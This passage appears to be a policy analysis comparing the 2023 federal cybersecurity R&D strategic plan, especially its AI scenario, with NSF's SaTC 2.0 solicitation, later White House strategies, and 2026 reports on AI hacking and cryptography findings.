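NITRD lists five priority areas on the plan's opening page. The body of the plan has only three, and the last two of the five appear there as "critical dependencies" that the other research relies on.

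- Human-centered cybersecurity: design systems around what people need and can manage. NITRD cited estimates that 70 to 90 percent of cyberattacks exploit people's actions. It wanted tools that catch a phishing message without relying on the recipient to notice it.
- Trustworthiness: give people and machines evidence for trusting one another. Two hospitals that exchange records, for example, might have systems that negotiate what proof of identity and security each must supply.
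- Cyber resilience: keep essential functions going during an attack, even on systems that attackers have already broken into. The four defensive elements of 2019 (deter, protect, detect and respond) are now part of this area.
- Metrics: find sound ways to measure security. Many of the measures in use are no help with decisions, and other organizations often can't reuse them.
- Research infrastructure: build shared test facilities and data sets to replace a patchwork of separate platforms.

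Negotiated trust in the 2023 plan resembles the "tailored trustworthy spaces" of the 2011 plan. NITRD also repeated, almost unchanged, the working group's 2010 complaint that incentives to use existing security solutions were weak.

NITRD deliberately described the capabilities it wanted and left the approach to researchers, rather than specifying technical problems such as building a better intrusion detector. But it also dropped the last remaining numerical target, the 2019 plan's target for software defects. None of the 2023 plan's "research actions" has a numerical target or a date, and NITRD did not sort them into near-term, mid-term and long-term objectives, although the 2014 Act requires this.

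The three application scenarios are the software and hardware supply chain, secure and trustworthy AI, and clean energy, all of which the president or Congress had already singled out.

### The AI scenario

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven attributes of trustworthy AI, including fairness, privacy and explainability. NITRD left several of these to the national AI research plan and concentrated on safety, security and resilience. It was particularly concerned about large language models and other generative AI. The scenario has three objectives.

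Research on formal assurance aims to show that an AI system is secure before anyone relies on it. Ordinary testing cannot cover every situation the system will meet, and defenses are improvised. NIST had pointed to a lack of machine-learning algorithms that are information-theoretically secure, meaning safe even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. NITRD hoped formal methods could provide some guarantees, such as a proof that no small change to an image will alter how a model classifies it. Such proofs are hard to produce for large models, so NITRD asked for methods that scale. It also wanted a standard way to assess the cybersecurity of frontier AI.

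The objective on verifiable and resilient systems is about withstanding attacks, including inputs designed to fool a model. Existing defenses had proved brittle, partly because researchers had designed each one for a single kind of attack. NITRD wanted better defenses and a theory of how robust AI can be. It also wanted research on how to stop models from leaking their training data and how to let several institutions train a model together without pooling their data.

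The objective on collaboration between people and AI goes well beyond security. It includes alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals of its developers and users. Alignment was not among the AI goals in 2019. NITRD expected people to lose trust in AI systems as misalignment became apparent. In one of its examples, autonomous agents would work with human analysts to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks.

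The table covers the scenario and the research actions on AI elsewhere in the plan.

| Part of the 2023 plan | Research on AI | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI scenario: formal assurance | Measure the security risks of frontier AI; standardize assessments; apply formal methods to large models; improve engineering practices | Security of AI systems |
| AI scenario: verifiable and resilient systems | Test systems that have several AI components; resist attacks; protect training data | Security of AI systems |
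| AI scenario: human-AI collaboration | Develop trusted teamwork; demonstrate alignment | Mostly general reliability |
| Education and automation | Automate low-level security tasks; protect systems with AI; train people to use AI and counter AI-enabled threats | Defensive tool; attackers' hands |
| Supply chain | Make AI-assisted design and development tools more reliable | General reliability |
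| Clean energy | Predict anomalies with machine learning | Defensive tool |

Nine of the scenario's eleven research actions are about the security of AI systems. NITRD discussed AI as a defensive tool mainly in the section on education, as a way to relieve an overstretched workforce of routine tasks.

Attackers' use of AI again gets the least attention. NITRD warned that AI makes phishing and other deception more convincing, but the only research action that mentions AI-enabled threats is about training the workforce. Another action, on forensic methods for detecting manipulated media, would help against deepfakes but doesn't mention AI.

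### Was the move a demotion?

NITRD described the priority areas as fundamental challenges and the scenarios as specific topics of strategic importance. AI's change from a priority area to a scenario can be read as a demotion, since a scenario sounds less important.

However, all six priority areas of 2019 lost that status. NITRD replaced a list made up mostly of technologies with a list of qualities that any system should have, and AI no longer fitted. Privacy and workforce development became objectives within larger areas, and quantum information science disappeared from the plan, which does not contain the word "quantum". AI fared better than most of the others, going from four bullet points to about four pages, more than either of the other scenarios received.

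The text gives only limited support to another possible explanation, that AI lost its separate place because it now matters everywhere. AI appears in the sections on education, policy, supply chains, clean energy and research infrastructure, but not in those on trust, resilience or metrics. Even the list of research on detecting attacks, an obvious use for machine learning, refers only to "scalable mathematical techniques" for searching large logs.

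The 2023 plan therefore has more on AI than the 2019 plan, but it covers a narrower range of topics. It gives more attention to the security of AI systems, and the use of AI for cyber defense is less prominent than it was in 2019.

The roadmap for the new plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2024), reflects some of this confusion. The National Security Agency's work on "autonomous cyber defense" is not marked under AI, but a Homeland Security program called "Cyber Machine Learning" is. SaTC is marked in eleven of the twelve columns, all except clean energy. The roadmap has no columns for metrics or research infrastructure, two of the plan's five priority areas, so it does not show who is working on them.

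### SaTC 2.0

NSF issued the current solicitation, NSF 25-515, in fiscal year 2025. The program is now called "Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace", though NSF kept the abbreviation SaTC. In NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, trust is the "core tenet" and covers confidence in the security, privacy and resilience of cyberspace. Research proposals must explain which notion of trust and what threat or malicious intent they address.

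NSF also simplified the awards. The previous solicitation, NSF 24-504, had separate classes for small and medium projects and a designation for moving research into practice. The main types are now:

| Type | Purpose | Maximum budget | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RES | Research | $1.2 million | Four years |
| EDU | Education and training | $500,000, or $600,000 with education research | Three years |
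| SEED | Special topics that NSF announces separately | $300,000 | Two years |

NSF expected to make about 60 research and 15 education awards a year, but has since stopped taking education proposals. The expected budget is $60 million a year, down from $69 million in NSF 24-504. The engineering directorate was a partner in the earlier solicitation but is not listed in the new one.

"Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" is one of SaTC's five broad topics. The others are computing and communication systems, foundations such as cryptography, human aspects, and information ecosystems. NSF's short paragraph on the AI topic covers attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI against people and systems, and AI that predicts, detects or responds to attacks. This is broader than the AI scenario in the 2023 plan. NSF also made AI more prominent just after NITRD removed it from the priority areas,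 which is hard to explain if SaTC simply follows the plans.

NSF also added the security of generative AI as a topic in NSF 24-504, probably before the December 2023 plan, since the document's number suggests a date early in fiscal year 2024. NSF 24-504 still listed the six critical dependencies of the 2016 plan.

NSF dropped that list in NSF 25-515 and called the new solicitation "strongly aligned" with the 2023 plan. As evidence, NSF quoted two passages about shifting the advantage to defenders and making systems costlier to attack than to defend. Both are in the plan, but NITRD was quoting the White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. They state the strategy's goals and don't identify any of the plan's research priorities.

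The themes and wording the two documents share are better signs of a connection. Trust, resilience and human behavior are central to both, and both use the phrase "information ecosystems". But as with the earlier plans, common authorship could explain this. Four of the 19 people on the plan's writing team came from NSF, including Jeremy Epstein, listed in NSF 24-504 as SaTC's lead program director. NSF also drew on other sources, including a vision statement from the research community from August 2023, four months before the plan.

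SaTC covers less of the plan than it did. NITRD called the transition of research into practice critical, but NSF removed SaTC's designation for such projects and referred them to other NSF programs. NSF also closed the education part of SaTC in 2025, although education remained one of the plan's objectives. NSF as a whole may still cover both subjects.

### The plan under a new administration

The 2023 plan came from the Biden administration, and some of it fits poorly with the current government's priorities. For example, NITRD told research funding agencies to reduce inequities and chose clean energy as a scenario. But the plan appears to be in force, since NITRD was still presenting it as the replacement for the 2019 plan in May 2026. NSF updated its listing for NSF 25-515 on October 5, 2026, and the solicitation remains open.

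There was also no sign of a successor by late June 2026. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), part of its list of public notices, has no call for comments on a new cybersecurity plan. NITRD asked for comments 13 months before the 2019 plan and ten months before the 2023 plan. The next plan is due in December 2027, so a request on a similar schedule would not come until sometime between November 2026 and February 2027.

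The government has moved faster to replace its national AI research plan. In April 2025, NITRD asked how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan and received 332 responses. NSF 25-515 cites that earlier plan.

Cybersecurity research policy has changed in emphasis, but much of the 2023 framework survives. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) came out in May 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year it covers. Its section on cybersecurity and privacy closely follows NITRD's 2023 plan without naming it. "Protect People and Society" has become "Protecting the American people", and the passage on resilience repeats the criticism that cybersecurity has focused on "prevention, protection, and restoration". The supplement also changes the 2023 concern about a lack of ways to establish trustworthiness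 to one about a lack of ways to establish security.

That section omits clean energy. It also omits research on how manipulated information persuades people, which had its own objective in the 2023 plan. The council particularly emphasizes secure AI, partly because AI lets less skilled attackers operate at scale. It also lists countering AI-driven cyber threats among the government's AI research areas, so attackers' use of AI is more prominent here than in that plan.

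The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), a seven-page document released on March 6, 2026, gives more weight to using AI for defense. It would speed up the adoption of AI to defend networks, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Its examples of agencies that would be involved are the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, not NSF.

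NSF gets its direction mainly from general guidance on research budgets. Friedman (2025), in *White House highlights national security in joint memo*, reported that the White House told agencies in its September 2025 memorandum for FY2027 to focus on national security and AI. A later memorandum sets the priorities for FY2028. The White House's August 2026 *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) supplements that memorandum with more detailed guidance. It lists AI and cybersecurity among the technologies that "relevant agencies" should prioritize, and calls for AI that detects anomalies in industrial control systems. These requests are broad enough that an agency could meet them through many programs, and they do not require NSF to maintain SaTC or spend a particular amount on AI security.

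### Hacking and codebreaking by AI in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations were given access to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

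The 2023 plan covers part of the defense against such a model. NITRD called for programming languages that rule out common memory errors, better tools for finding flaws before products go on sale, and detection of previously unknown malware. These would help against both human and AI attackers. The research action on the "security risks posed by frontier AI" could be read broadly to include hacking ability, but the surrounding text is about whether AI systems are secure enough to use. No objective specifically covers measuring how well AI can attack. Researchers could propose such work under SaTC 2.0's AI topic, though NSF excludes projects that focus primarily on developing or using offensive techniques.

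The plan offers less guidance on a second development. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer U.S. standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

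NITRD called for advances in cryptography, including methods that work on encrypted data or on devices with little computing power. It also wanted secure ways to update software, which would help organizations replace weak algorithms. But none of the plan's objectives covers AI that discovers mathematical weaknesses or the move to quantum-resistant standards. The White House included modernizing cryptography in its August 2026 strategy. NSF lists both cryptography and quantum computing under SaTC 2.0's "Foundations" topic, so researchers can seek grants for this work without waiting for a new plan.
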